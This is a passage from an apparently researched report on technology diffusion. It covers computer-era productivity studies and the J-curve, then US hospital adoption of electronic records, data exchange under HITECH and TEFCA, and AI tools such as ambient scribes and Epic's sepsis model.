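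Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated in a 1998 article, *Beyond the Productivity Paradox*, that firms with both computers and decentralised work were about 5 per cent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how people worked could end up worse off than if they had done nothing. The main weakness of these studies is that the researchers recorded each firm's organisation only once, so they could not track what happened when a firm reorganised. Good management could also explain the pattern, as with the firms that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise.

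The firms in these studies all had computers, so they resemble the ready sites described earlier. The studies attribute much of the difference between the firms to how they organised work.

Triplett's figures also suggest that equipment was a smaller obstacle for computers than for electric motors. The price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, whereas electricity prices began to fall only in the fourth decade of electric power. Offices quickly discarded their mechanical calculators, while mills kept their water wheels. Triplett therefore doubted that the history of electricity was a reason to expect a late surge from computers. He also argued that firms computerise their most valuable tasks first, so each later use is worth less. He published these doubts in May 1998, when the productivity revival was already under way. He was more accurate about prices than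 about the prospects for a surge, since falling prices are why firms bought so many computers in the late 1990s.

### How the productivity J-curve works

When firms spend heavily on reorganisation, the spending distorts the statistics. Sytsma gives the example of a company that spends $100 million on a factory, which national statisticians record as investment. If the company instead spends $100 million on developing an AI model, redesigning its processes and retraining its staff, they record much of it as an operating cost. The staff have produced something of lasting value, but it does not appear as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) worked out how this affects measured TFP in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

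A simplified version of their argument takes a firm whose workers and machines stay the same. Call its counted output *Y* and the value of its uncounted investment *U*, so that its total output is *Y* + *U*. Past uncounted investment has left it with a stock of hidden assets, *N*. Let *u* be the share of total output that goes into uncounted investment, and *s* the share that the hidden assets account for. Then, for small changes,

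**measured TFP growth = true TFP growth + *s* × growth of *N* − *u* × (growth of *U* − growth of *Y*).**

The middle and last terms are both measurement errors. The last term lowers measured growth when uncounted investment grows faster than counted output, as it does early on. The middle term raises measured growth later, as the hidden assets accumulate, because they add to output but statisticians do not count them.

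Suppose a firm can produce $100 million a year with its workers and machines. It spends three years reorganising, and each dollar's worth of this work adds 20 cents to its annual output from the following year.

| Year | Work spent on reorganising | Hidden assets at start of year | Total output | Output the statisticians count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
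| 2 | 20 | 10 | 102 | 82 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 106 | 96 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 108 | 108 |

The firm's workers and machines never change, so measured TFP follows the last column. It falls by 10 per cent in the first year and about 9 per cent in the second, then rises by 17 and 12.5 per cent, roughly tracing a J over time. True TFP does not change. The extra 8 in year 4 is the return on $40 million of assets, like the return a new machine would earn. Measured TFP is therefore too low in the first three years of the reorganisation and too high at the end.

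Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their model to the United States, estimating the hidden assets mainly from the stock market, where investors often value a firm at far more than the recorded cost of what it owns. After adjusting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent above the official figure. If their model is right, American firms were still in the early part of the curve, where the uncounted investment outweighs the return on hidden assets. The estimate depends on share prices, which also rise when a firm gains market power or when investors are too optimistic.

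### Whether the uncounted output is large enough

More than 70 per cent of private American computer investment went into trade, finance, property and services, where output is hard to measure. For example, customers valued being able to withdraw money from cash machines at midnight, but banks usually did not charge for this, so it added nothing to measured output.

Triplett accepted that measurement errors may hide some of what computers contributed, but he did not think they could explain the slowdown after 1973. For that, the errors would have had to grow, or the badly measured industries would have had to expand enough to matter. He found little evidence that the errors had grown, and he found that the industries had expanded too little. Any such change would also have been gradual, but the slowdown was abrupt.

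Syverson similarly argued in a 2017 article that mismeasurement explains little of the later productivity slowdown. By 2015 the United States was producing about $2.7 trillion a year less than it would have if growth had not slowed, and estimates of the uncounted value of internet services were far smaller. The slowdown was also no larger in countries that used more digital technology.

Both arguments are mostly about uncounted benefits to consumers, while the J-curve is about uncounted investment by firms. But the J-curve also seems too small to explain most of the slowdown. If the 15.9 per cent gap had built up evenly between 1973 and 2017, it would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to TFP growth. TFP growth fell by 1.7 points after 1973, so the correction would make up about a fifth of the loss. The gap may not have built up evenly, though, and may have mattered more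 in some years. Oliner and colleagues found that counting hidden investment raises measured growth in 1995–2000 and lowers it after 2000. The J-curve predicts this pattern, since firms were investing heavily in the first period and benefiting from that investment in the second. The correction therefore does not remove the slump that followed the boom.

### A few industries or most of them

The economist Robert Gordon argued that the revival in productivity growth came partly from computer manufacturers and otherwise from the business cycle and changes in how statisticians measured prices. Computer manufacturers' output per hour grew by 35.1 per cent a year in 1995–99, up from 25.1 per cent in 1972–95, and their share of business output rose from 0.9 to 1.5 per cent. Their contribution to national productivity growth therefore rose by 0.3 percentage points (0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1). If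 Gordon was right, the businesses that bought the computers gained no extra productivity from them.

The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished productivity growth that rises evenly across industries, like dough with yeast in it, from growth that pops up in unconnected places, like mushrooms. He found the mushroom pattern in the late twentieth century, while David and Wright found the yeast pattern in the 1920s. A general-purpose technology should raise productivity across many industries, and growth in the 1970s and 1980s did not look like that.

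Oliner and Sichel agreed with Gordon about the computer makers but attributed another 0.45 points to the use of IT in other businesses. Oliner and colleagues later adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment over the business cycle, and still found that IT was a main driver of the 1995–2000 revival. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as a gain, since buying more computers can raise output per hour without raising TFP. Stiroh had found this pattern in industry data for the years before the revival.

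### Putting a date on the payoff

Defenders of a disappointing technology can always say that the payoff has not come yet, and Solow's review complained about this. Cohen and Zysman had written that they did not need to show a break in productivity growth, because the results would depend on how effectively firms used the new machines. Solow called this a cop-out. In 1999 Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve produced a model similar to the later J-curve, in which the disruption of installing computers had outweighed their benefits since the mid-1970s. It implied that computers would start to add to growth once the investment boom ended, eventually by about half a percentage point a year, but he gave no date. Oliner and Sichel objected that computers need expensive support long after installation, so the costs would not drop away as his model assumed.

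The boom ended in 2000, and productivity growth rose for the next few years. This is roughly what one would expect if firms had stopped spending time on installation and begun to benefit from it, although the evidence on cost cutting suggests another explanation. Oliner and colleagues estimated that hidden investment had been weak since 2000 and warned that this could hold back later growth. Growth did slow, but their central forecast was still too high, and they had inferred hidden investment from IT spending rather than observing it.

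Studies of individual firms provide a better basis for predicting when gains will appear. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found much larger productivity gains from computers after five to seven years than after one. Their data covered only eight years, so seven was the longest interval they could test, and the gains may have kept growing after that. Someone who expects another technology to follow the same pattern could reasonably predict visible gains within about seven years of a firm's investment, and would be wrong if none appeared.

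## Electronic medical records and the exchange of data between hospitals

American hospitals used computers for billing and laboratory work long before they kept patients' notes on them. An electronic medical record (EMR) is a patient's digital record and the software that holds it. American official sources usually call it an electronic health record (EHR). In 2008 fewer than one hospital in ten had even a basic one, but by 2018 almost all did, after the government covered part of the cost. Moving records between hospitals has taken longer, because it also depends on what other hospitals and their software suppliers do.

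### Paying hospitals to install records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, has measured hospitals' adoption of electronic records in several ways. Its "basic" definition covers software that lets staff document a patient's care, place orders and see test results. According to ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), 9 per cent of hospitals had such software in 2008, 44 per cent in 2012 and 98 per cent in 2018. ONC also tracks the share of hospitals whose software has passed a federal certification programme, which was 91 per cent in 2012 and has been 99 per cent since 2014.

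The often-quoted rise from 9 to 99 per cent in hospitals' adoption of electronic records combines two measures, one of basic systems and one of certified systems. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) combines them this way in a chart. No hospital had a certified system in 2008, because the certification programme did not exist yet. In 2012 the two measures were 47 percentage points apart, partly because ONC counted a hospital as having certified software once it had signed a contract. The basic measure better reflects actual use, and it still rose from almost none to almost all hospitals in ten years. Factories took more than thirty years to make a comparable switch to electric motors.

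Before 2009, hospitals mentioned lack of money most often as an obstacle to adopting electronic records. In the survey for *Use of Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals* (Jha, DesRoches and colleagues, 2009), 74 per cent of hospitals without a system said they lacked the capital to buy one, and 36 per cent expected doctors to resist.

Congress responded with the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of the 2009 economic stimulus law. It offered hospitals and doctors as much as $27 billion over ten years through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Medicare calculated each hospital's payment from a base of $2 million, plus $200 for every patient discharged in the year from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. It multiplied the total by roughly the share of the hospital's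 inpatient days that it covered. The hospital received the full amount in the first year, then three quarters, half and a quarter of it in the next three.

For a hospital with 10,000 discharges where Medicare covered 40 per cent of inpatient days, the calculation would have started from $2 million + 8,851 × $200, or about $3.8 million. The hospital's first payment would have been 40 per cent of that, about $1.5 million, and its payments over four years would have totalled about $3.8 million.

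Penalties followed the payments. A hospital that did not qualify lost a quarter of the annual increase in its Medicare rates in fiscal year 2015, half in 2016, and three quarters from 2017.

To qualify, a hospital had to show "meaningful use" of certified software. For example, in the first stage, which began in 2011, doctors had to order at least one drug by computer for more than 30 per cent of patients on medication. The first-stage rule on exchanging data was much weaker. A hospital had to test once whether its system could send clinical information to another organisation, and the government accepted a failed test. Hospitals did not have to send summaries electronically until the second stage, from 2014, when they had to do so for more than a tenth of the patients they transferred or referred elsewhere.

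### How much of the rise the payments caused

Hospitals were already buying electronic health record systems before the HITECH Act of 2009 introduced incentive payments, so some of the later growth would have happened anyway. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017), in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*, compared acute-care hospitals, which were eligible for the payments, with psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, which were not. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year from 2011 to 2015. Among ineligible hospitals it rose by 0.1 and then 3.3 points a year. Annual growth therefore increased by about 8 points more among eligible hospitals.

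The estimate assumes that eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up adoption only as much as ineligible ones did. That may be wrong, since the ineligible psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals were buying few EMRs, while acute hospitals may have been near the point where adoption speeds up on its own.

Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2015) estimated a smaller effect in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals*. They studied independent hospitals and used a looser definition of adoption, under which 48 per cent had an EMR in 2008 and 77 per cent in 2011. They estimated that without HITECH, adoption would have been 67 per cent in 2011 and would still have reached 77 per cent by 2013. On this estimate, the government paid 77 of every 100 hospitals to get 10 more to adopt, so each extra adoption cost $48 million.

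The second study ends in 2011, the first year of payments and four years before the penalties began. It therefore provides little evidence about the hospitals that adopted last, which were probably those that most needed the money or most feared the penalties. HITECH probably brought adoption forward by at least two years at a typical hospital and by more at poorer ones. In either case, payment, an institutional condition, removed a gap in infrastructure.

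### What two hospitals need in common

To use another hospital's record of a patient, a hospital needs the two organisations to match at five levels.

| Layer | What both sides need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Patient identity | A way to tell that two records belong to the same person | One hospital has "Liz Brown" and the other has "Elizabeth Browne" at an old address |
| Data format | A file structure that both systems can read | The record arrives as a scanned picture of a page |
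| Vocabulary | The same code for the same test, drug or diagnosis | One laboratory writes "creatinine" and the other uses a house code |
| Network | A connection, and a directory of whom to ask | The two hospitals belong to different networks |
| Legal permission | A law and a contract that allow the disclosure | The request is for a purpose that the contract does not mention |

If each of the five layers worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, only 59 per cent of requests would succeed (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

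The United States has no national patient number. In 1998 Congress barred the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from spending money to introduce one. Hospitals instead match patients by name, date of birth and address. The main privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital share records for treatment without asking the patient but does not require it to.

The industry has largely settled on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard from the organisation HL7, as the format for exchanging records. FHIR divides a record into small units called resources, such as a patient, a prescription or a test result, and specifies the fields each one contains. A program requests a resource over the internet much as a browser requests a web page. If an app requests a patient's kidney tests, it receives a list of results, each with a code, a value, a unit and a date, so nobody has to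 read through a long document to find them.

The approach that predates FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, sends a whole summary document. Hospitals have made FHIR available to patients faster than they have used it among themselves. In 2024, 70 per cent let patients reach their records through FHIR-enabled apps, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. But regional exchanges, which pass records between local hospitals and clinics, reported little use of FHIR in the 2025 survey described in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* (2026). David Kendrick, an adviser to the exchanges' association, said most hospitals and clinics were not ready for it, even where their vendor claimed to be.

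FHIR does not guarantee that the data it carries are correct. A laboratory can put its own internal code in the field meant for a standard one. The usual standard for laboratory tests is a list of codes called LOINC, and in the same survey 15 per cent of regional exchanges said they had to translate all or most of the results they received into it. In TechTarget's *Where healthcare stands on interoperability in 2026* (2026), Edward Yurcisin, of a body that measures the quality of health plans, said that data from a FHIR connection "may not be clean".

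### How far exchange has spread

Interoperability is the ability of separate record systems to find, send, receive and integrate each other's data. Integrating means that the software files outside data in the patient's own record, so nobody has to retype it. ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) gives the percentage of hospitals that do each:

| | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 | 2025 |
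|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 78 | 89 | 92 | 96 |
| Receive | 56 | 78 | 87 | 93 |
| Find | 48 | 65 | 84 | 94 |
| Integrate | 40 | 62 | 78 | 79 |
| All four | 23 | 46 | 70 | 76 |

Integration has barely changed since 2022 and now limits the total. Even if every hospital could send, receive and find data, the bottom row would rise only from 76 to 79 per cent. Integration also depends more than the other steps on format and vocabulary.

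Hospitals have mostly added electronic channels alongside the old ones. Patel and colleagues report that the share sending records through national networks rose from 35 per cent in 2018 to 75 per cent in 2025, while the share sending them by post or fax went from 71 to 73 per cent. These shares include hospitals that use a channel only rarely.

### TEFCA and its conflicting totals

Until recently, a hospital might have needed separate contracts to join a regional exchange, its software vendor's network and a national network. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told ONC to support a common agreement between networks. ONC published the resulting Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) in January 2022, and it began operating in December 2023.

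As ONC's *Data Liquidity, Affordability, and Access* (2026) explains, a hospital or clinic connects to one approved network, and the 11 approved networks connect to each other under one set of contracts and technical rules. A doctor in Ohio can therefore ask for records held in Texas without the two hospitals signing an agreement. The rules allow requests for six purposes: treatment, payment, health care operations, public health, decisions about government benefits and patients' requests for their own records.

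Official totals for participation in TEFCA differ widely, mainly because some count organisations and others count sites or connections. In August 2025 ONC's *TEFCA’s growing, are you in?* reported more than 9,200 organisations with 41,000 connections. *TEFCA Connections* (2025), from The Sequoia Project, the non-profit that runs TEFCA for the government, listed 42,601 participants that month but noted that a large health system may have several listings. A year later, The Sequoia Project's *ONC Increases Funding for TEFCA RCE in New Contract Year* (2026) gave 23,000 organisations and 100,000 sites, though its headline calls the sites organisations. Both years had about four and a half sites per organisation, so the counts are consistent. ONC's February 2026 figure of 71,000 "sites or organizations" fits the series for sites.

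At the latest count, TEFCA included more than 110,000 clinical sites, according to *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* (Pennic, 2026), which reported in November that the veterans' and military health systems had joined. The country has only about 6,000 hospitals, so most of these sites must be clinics and doctors' offices.

Hospitals' own answers are a better guide to their participation. In ONC's *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospitals’ Awareness of and Plans to Participate* (2026), 43 per cent of hospitals said in 2025 that they took part, and another 37 per cent said they planned to. ONC sometimes reports the combined figure of 80 per cent. Only 22 per cent of regional exchanges had joined, and of those, 56 per cent said only a few of their members took part. To join, 47 per cent of exchanges mentioned having made or planned changes to legal agreements or policies, and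 35 per cent mentioned changes to technical infrastructure.

Traffic has grown even faster than membership. Organisations had exchanged about 10 million documents through TEFCA by January 2025 and more than 1.5 billion by August 2026. When HHS announced the billionth record in June 2026, it said the total had risen from 10 million in less than a year, but about 17 months had passed since January 2025. These counts don't measure how many documents doctors opened.

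### Who gains from not sharing

A hospital can lose money by sharing records, even when the patient benefits. In a hypothetical example, a hospital that repeats a scan the patient already had at a rival might charge $1,000 and spend $300 on staff and materials, leaving it $700. If it instead gets the old scan through a data link, it earns nothing from the scan and has to pay for the link, while the insurer saves $1,000. The rival also has a reason to keep the scan to itself, because a patient whose history is hard to move is more likely to come back.

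Vendors have similar motives. A hospital that cannot easily get its data out of one system will hesitate to buy another, and a vendor with many customers benefits if exchange works best among those customers. Vendors can also charge for each connection. In a survey of 89 regional exchanges, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Most EHR vendors still applying information blocking practices, study finds*, 42 per cent complained of unreasonably high prices.

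In *Health Information Exchange, System Size and Information Silos*, Miller and Tucker (2014) found signs of this behaviour. Hospitals in larger groups were more likely to share records within the group but less likely to share them with outside hospitals. By contrast, 51 per cent of hospitals in multi-hospital systems take part in TEFCA, compared with 25 per cent of independent hospitals. Larger groups have more technical staff, and their vendors may do much of the work of joining. More than 1,000 hospitals and health systems have joined through the software company Epic alone, according to *Epic connects 17 healthcare organizations to federal health information network* in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital that joins may still be slow to use the network.

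The Cures Act prohibited "information blocking", which is any practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires it or an official exception covers it. The rules have applied since April 2021. Vendors and networks face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and hospitals can lose part of their Medicare payments.

Reports of information blocking have since become less common. According to ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders' Perceptions of Information Blocking* (2026), 42 per cent of hospitals thought they had encountered it in 2021, but only 19 per cent did in 2025. The share that said other providers shared data only with favoured partners, or steered them to proprietary systems, fell from 32 to 12 per cent. According to Olsen's *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (2026), the share of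 regional exchanges reporting possible blocking fell from over 90 per cent in 2019 to 71 per cent in 2025. Exchanges probably report more blocking than hospitals because each deals with many vendors and providers, any of which could block data.

The law may not be the only cause of this. According to The Sequoia Project, the public had sent ONC more than 1,700 possible claims by 2026, but ONC's *TEFCA, America’s National Interoperability Network, Reaches Nearly 500 Million Health Records Exchanged* (2026) reports that the agency opened its first oversight actions against software developers only in February of that year. Better networks were also spreading in the same years and would have removed some of the complaints. Hospitals can also have good reasons for caution. Headlines in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* report that Epic sued a network over alleged misuse of medical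 records, and that a telehealth company admitted in an Epic court case that it had shared records improperly.

### Having a link and using it

Hospital IT departments answer the surveys about data exchange, but doctors have to find the information during appointments. Patel and colleagues report a 2024 survey of more than 8,000 family physicians, which had almost no non-response because physicians had to complete it to keep their certification. Only 13 per cent often had outside medication data that arrived automatically and was easy to find and reconcile with the patient's existing list. The figure rises to 45 per cent if it includes those who had such data at least sometimes, although according to a note to the chart, the estimates reflect simulated improvements.

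The 13 per cent figure is for family doctors and the 76 per cent figure is for hospitals that do all four kinds of exchange, so the two are not directly comparable. The survey of doctors also set a much higher standard. But the doctors' answers suggest that the software they use matters as well as the network behind it. Among doctors satisfied with how their system helped them get outside information, 30 per cent said that tracking it down took substantial effort. The figure was 55 per cent among dissatisfied doctors, about the same as among those whose system could not get outside information at all.

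AI tools built into the hospital record system would have the same problem, because a medication list that a doctor cannot find or trust is also a poor input for software.

### The savings forecast and the results

The case for spending public money on EMRs rested partly on a forecast from RAND, a research institute. *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005) estimated that widespread use could eventually save more than $81 billion a year, about 4 per cent of national health spending at the time. Most of the savings would come from efficiency, such as shorter hospital stays and less time on paperwork. Better prevention and care of chronic disease might double the total.

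The RAND team took savings from earlier studies and scaled them up to a country where 90 per cent of hospitals and doctors had connected systems and had changed their work to suit them. The Congressional Budget Office objected in 2008, in *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology*, that this measured potential savings rather than likely ones, and pointed out that the team had left out studies that found no benefit.

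RAND later published its own review, *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information Technology* (Kellermann and Jones, 2013), which found mixed evidence on efficiency and safety, while annual health spending had risen by $800 billion. Kellermann and Jones blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and providers' failure to reorganise care. Rising spending does not refute the forecast, since spending might have risen more without EMRs. The forecast's conditions were also far from met in 2012, when 44 per cent of hospitals had a basic system. Within a few years, slow adoption could no longer explain the shortfall, but incomplete data exchange still can.

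Studies of individual hospitals are a better test, and they found little saving on average. *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (Agha, 2014) used Medicare claims to follow 3,900 hospitals from 1998 to 2005. After adopting the technology, hospitals billed about 1.3 per cent more. The study found no savings even five years after adoption, and little change in deaths, readmissions or harm from drugs.

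In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2014) studied operating costs at thousands of hospitals between 1996 and 2009 and found that, on average, costs rose slightly after a hospital adopted electronic medical records. They also compared hospitals by the computing skills available nearby, measured by how many local jobs were in industries that use computers heavily. Hospitals in areas rich in these skills had lower costs about three years after adoption, while costs elsewhere were still higher after six years.

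One explanation is that a hospital has to adapt an EMR extensively before it saves money. The hospital must build order forms, connect the system to the laboratory and the pharmacy, and train staff, all of which costs less where many people already know how to do it. This adaptation is an example of co-invention, and the pattern of higher costs followed by savings resembles the productivity J-curve. Areas with many computer workers also differ in other ways, such as wages and competition between hospitals, so skills may not explain all of the gap.

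The data end just before HITECH, when hospitals were still buying EMRs without a subsidy. Hospitals that later bought one because of HITECH's payments or penalties probably had less to gain and fewer skilled people to call on. HITECH did fund regional centres to advise small practices and rural hospitals, but most of the money went to providers that installed a certified system and met the rules for using it. Medicare's payment formula was based on a hospital's size and its share of Medicare patients, not on whether it could find people to make the system work.

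## AI tools built into the hospital record system

Almost every American hospital has had at least a basic electronic record system since 2018. Many AI tools run inside that system, taking patients' data from it and showing results on screens that staff already use. Hospitals are therefore a good place to study how AI spreads once the main infrastructure is in place.

### What hospitals reported from 2023 to 2025

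Predictive AI estimates how likely an event is, such as a patient falling or returning to hospital within a month. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades. Generative AI, which hospitals began using much more recently, produces new text, such as a summary of a patient's chart. The American Hospital Association asks about both in a yearly survey that the federal government helps fund. About half of hospitals answer, and researchers weight the answers to represent the rest.

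In 2024, 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI tied to their record system, up from 66 per cent in 2023. The table gives the percentage for different groups of hospitals.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the leading record vendor | 87 | 90 |
| Customers of other vendors | 48 | 50 |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 81 | 86 |
| Independent hospitals | 31 | 37 |
| Hospitals with 400 or more beds | 90 | 96 |
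| Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds | 53 | 59 |

More than nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI used it to estimate how inpatients' health would develop. The share of these hospitals using it for billing grew fastest, from 36 to 61 per cent in a year.

Generative AI spread faster. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5 per cent of 2,174 hospitals had it in their record system in 2024, and that another 24.7 per cent planned to add it within a year. If every hospital had kept to its plan, the share in 2025 would have been about 56 per cent. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that the actual share was 61 per cent. Its headline figure of 77 per cent includes tools outside the record system, which the 2024 figure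 left out.

A rise of 30 points in one year is about twice the yearly rise in adoption of electronic records among hospitals eligible for HITECH payments. Hospitals had no comparable subsidy for generative AI, but they already had the record systems that HITECH had helped pay for, and adding a program to an existing system takes much less work than replacing paper records.

The share of hospitals using predictive AI tied to the record system appears to have fallen to 57 per cent in 2025, but the survey had changed its questions, and Richwine and colleagues counted "don't know" as a no. When they included tools outside the record system, the share was 69 per cent.

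### The vendor gap

The leading vendor is Epic, which supplies a little over half of American hospitals. The 40-point gap between its customers and other hospitals is what we would expect if infrastructure determined how fast hospitals adopt AI. A program that predicts which patients will get worse needs a steady supply of vital signs and laboratory results, and somewhere to display its warnings. A vendor can build all of this into the record system, so the hospital does little more than switch the program on. If the vendor offers no such program, the hospital has to buy or write one and then connect it, so hospitals with electronic records may not be equally ready for AI. In 2024, 80 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their record vendor.

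But Epic's customers are also larger and richer than other hospitals, and such hospitals use more AI for reasons unrelated to their vendor. Everson and colleagues found that 76 per cent of Epic's customers were using generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 38 per cent of hospitals with records from Oracle, the second-largest vendor. When they adjusted for some of the other differences between hospitals, including size, ownership and profit margins, the gap fell from 38 percentage points to 22. The adjusted gap may understate the vendor's effect, because they also adjusted for hospitals' experience with predictive AI, which the vendor probably influenced.

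Richwine and colleagues made a similar adjustment to the 2025 survey data. Epic's customers were 21 percentage points more likely than similar hospitals with other vendors to use predictive AI, and 20 points more likely to use generative AI. The corresponding gaps between hospitals in multi-hospital systems and independent hospitals were 24 and 16 points.

Neither study could adjust for what managers wanted before they chose a vendor. A hospital that cares a lot about computing may choose Epic and also adopt AI early, in which case the estimated effect of the vendor would include the effect of the managers' enthusiasm. The 2025 data provide some evidence against this explanation. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, Epic's customers were 39 percentage points more likely than others to use models from their record vendor, but no more likely to use models from outside companies or to develop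 their own. Enthusiastic managers would probably have done more of all three, although some of Epic's customers might have bought outside tools if Epic had not offered its own. Members of multi-hospital systems, by contrast, were 43 percentage points more likely to develop their own models, which suggests that in-house development depends on money and technical staff.

The vendor gap is about as large for generative AI as for other AI, even though many generative tools need little from the patient's record. This suggests that data links don't explain the whole gap. Epic may also save hospitals work, since a hospital that buys AI from its existing vendor does not have to find, vet and negotiate with a new company. Some of the gap could come from vendors making it harder for outside companies to connect, which would be a problem of incentives rather than missing equipment.

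### Software that drafts visit notes

Doctors spend about 2.3 hours writing notes for every eight hours of scheduled patient care. An ambient scribe is software that drafts these notes. A microphone, often the one in the doctor's phone, picks up the conversation with the patient. Speech software separates the voices and produces a transcript, which a large language model turns into a structured note. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of a project in England, explains that the software can also write referral and discharge letters.

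The software needs little that a clinic does not already have. A link to the record system helps because the draft then appears in the right place. Without one, the doctor can copy the text across, which is how some products work, according to *Beyond human ears*. A program that predicts falls would not work at all without the link.

The software doesn't change anyone's authority either, since the doctor is still responsible for the note. Because the pharmacy, laboratory and ward can also carry on as before, the software is a point solution.

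In the 2025 survey, 73 per cent of hospitals used AI to draft visit notes, a higher share than for any of the other 15 purposes listed. Researchers at Duke Health and elsewhere asked 43 health systems about their use of AI, and Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* reports that drafting notes was the only use all 43 had adopted in some form. Hospitals did not have to wait for their record vendors to supply generative AI. Of those that had it, 85 per cent got some from an outside company and 61 per cent got some from their record vendor.

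Small rural hospitals may also have lagged less in adopting generative AI than predictive AI. Critical access hospitals, which have at most about 25 beds and are far from other hospitals, were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI. For generative AI the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the idea that tools with fewer requirements spread more evenly, but the evidence is weak because Richwine and colleagues found that most differences between the two adoption patterns were not statistically significant.

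These figures count a hospital as a user even if only a few of its doctors use the software. *Beyond human ears* describes a health system where more than 7,000 doctors used it for over 2.5 million visits in 14 months. That averages only about six visits per doctor per week, when a typical clinic doctor has around 25. The doctors probably did not all start at once, so the rate among those who had the software was higher.

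### How much time it saves

Randomised trials have found small time savings. The largest, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla, or work as usual in a control group for two months. Doctors with Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5 per cent relative to the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2). Doctors with DAX cut theirs by 1.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. Doctors using either product reported somewhat less exhaustion and a lighter workload, but said the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant errors.

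The doctors used the software in only about 30 per cent of visits. If the whole time saving with Nabla came from those visits, and they were otherwise typical, the software cut note time in them by about a third (9.5 ÷ 0.295 ≈ 32). The same calculation for DAX gives about 5 per cent. Doctors may have picked the visits where they expected the most help, so using Nabla for every visit would probably save less than a third.

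University of Wisconsin researchers ran a smaller trial with 66 doctors and other clinicians in more than one state, according to UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*. Time spent on documentation fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, and Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the notes were no worse.

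The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. It compared changes over time among the 1,809 who got the software with changes among those who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, clinicians with the software spent 16 minutes less on documentation, a cut of 10 per cent, and 13 minutes less in the record system overall. They saw one extra patient every two weeks, worth about $167 a month in billing. They did about as much work outside office hours as before.

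The study was not randomised, and clinicians at four of the five health systems chose whether to have the software. Those who expected to benefit probably signed up first, so a hospital that gave it to everyone might save less time per person. All five health systems used Epic, so the study cannot show whether the software saves less time with other record systems.

Clinicians who used AI scribes for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes on documentation. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that only 32 per cent of users reached this level, or 43 per cent excluding the 452 people whose level of use was unknown.

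*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled several studies, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty, and its estimate is compatible with no savings. Doctors may like the software for reasons other than speed, such as being able to look at the patient instead of the screen.

Software that drafts notes reached most hospitals within about three years, but doctors used it in only a minority of visits in the studies that measured this, and it saved perhaps a tenth of the time they spend on notes. Every doctor in the trials had the software, so lack of access does not explain the low use. One reason may be that the drafts still contain errors, so doctors have to read each one closely enough to catch them.

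### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives, so it is an obvious target for prediction. Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model used each patient's data from the record system to produce a risk score from 0 to 100, which hospitals could use to trigger alerts. Hospitals already had the infrastructure to run the model, but its predictions were often poor.

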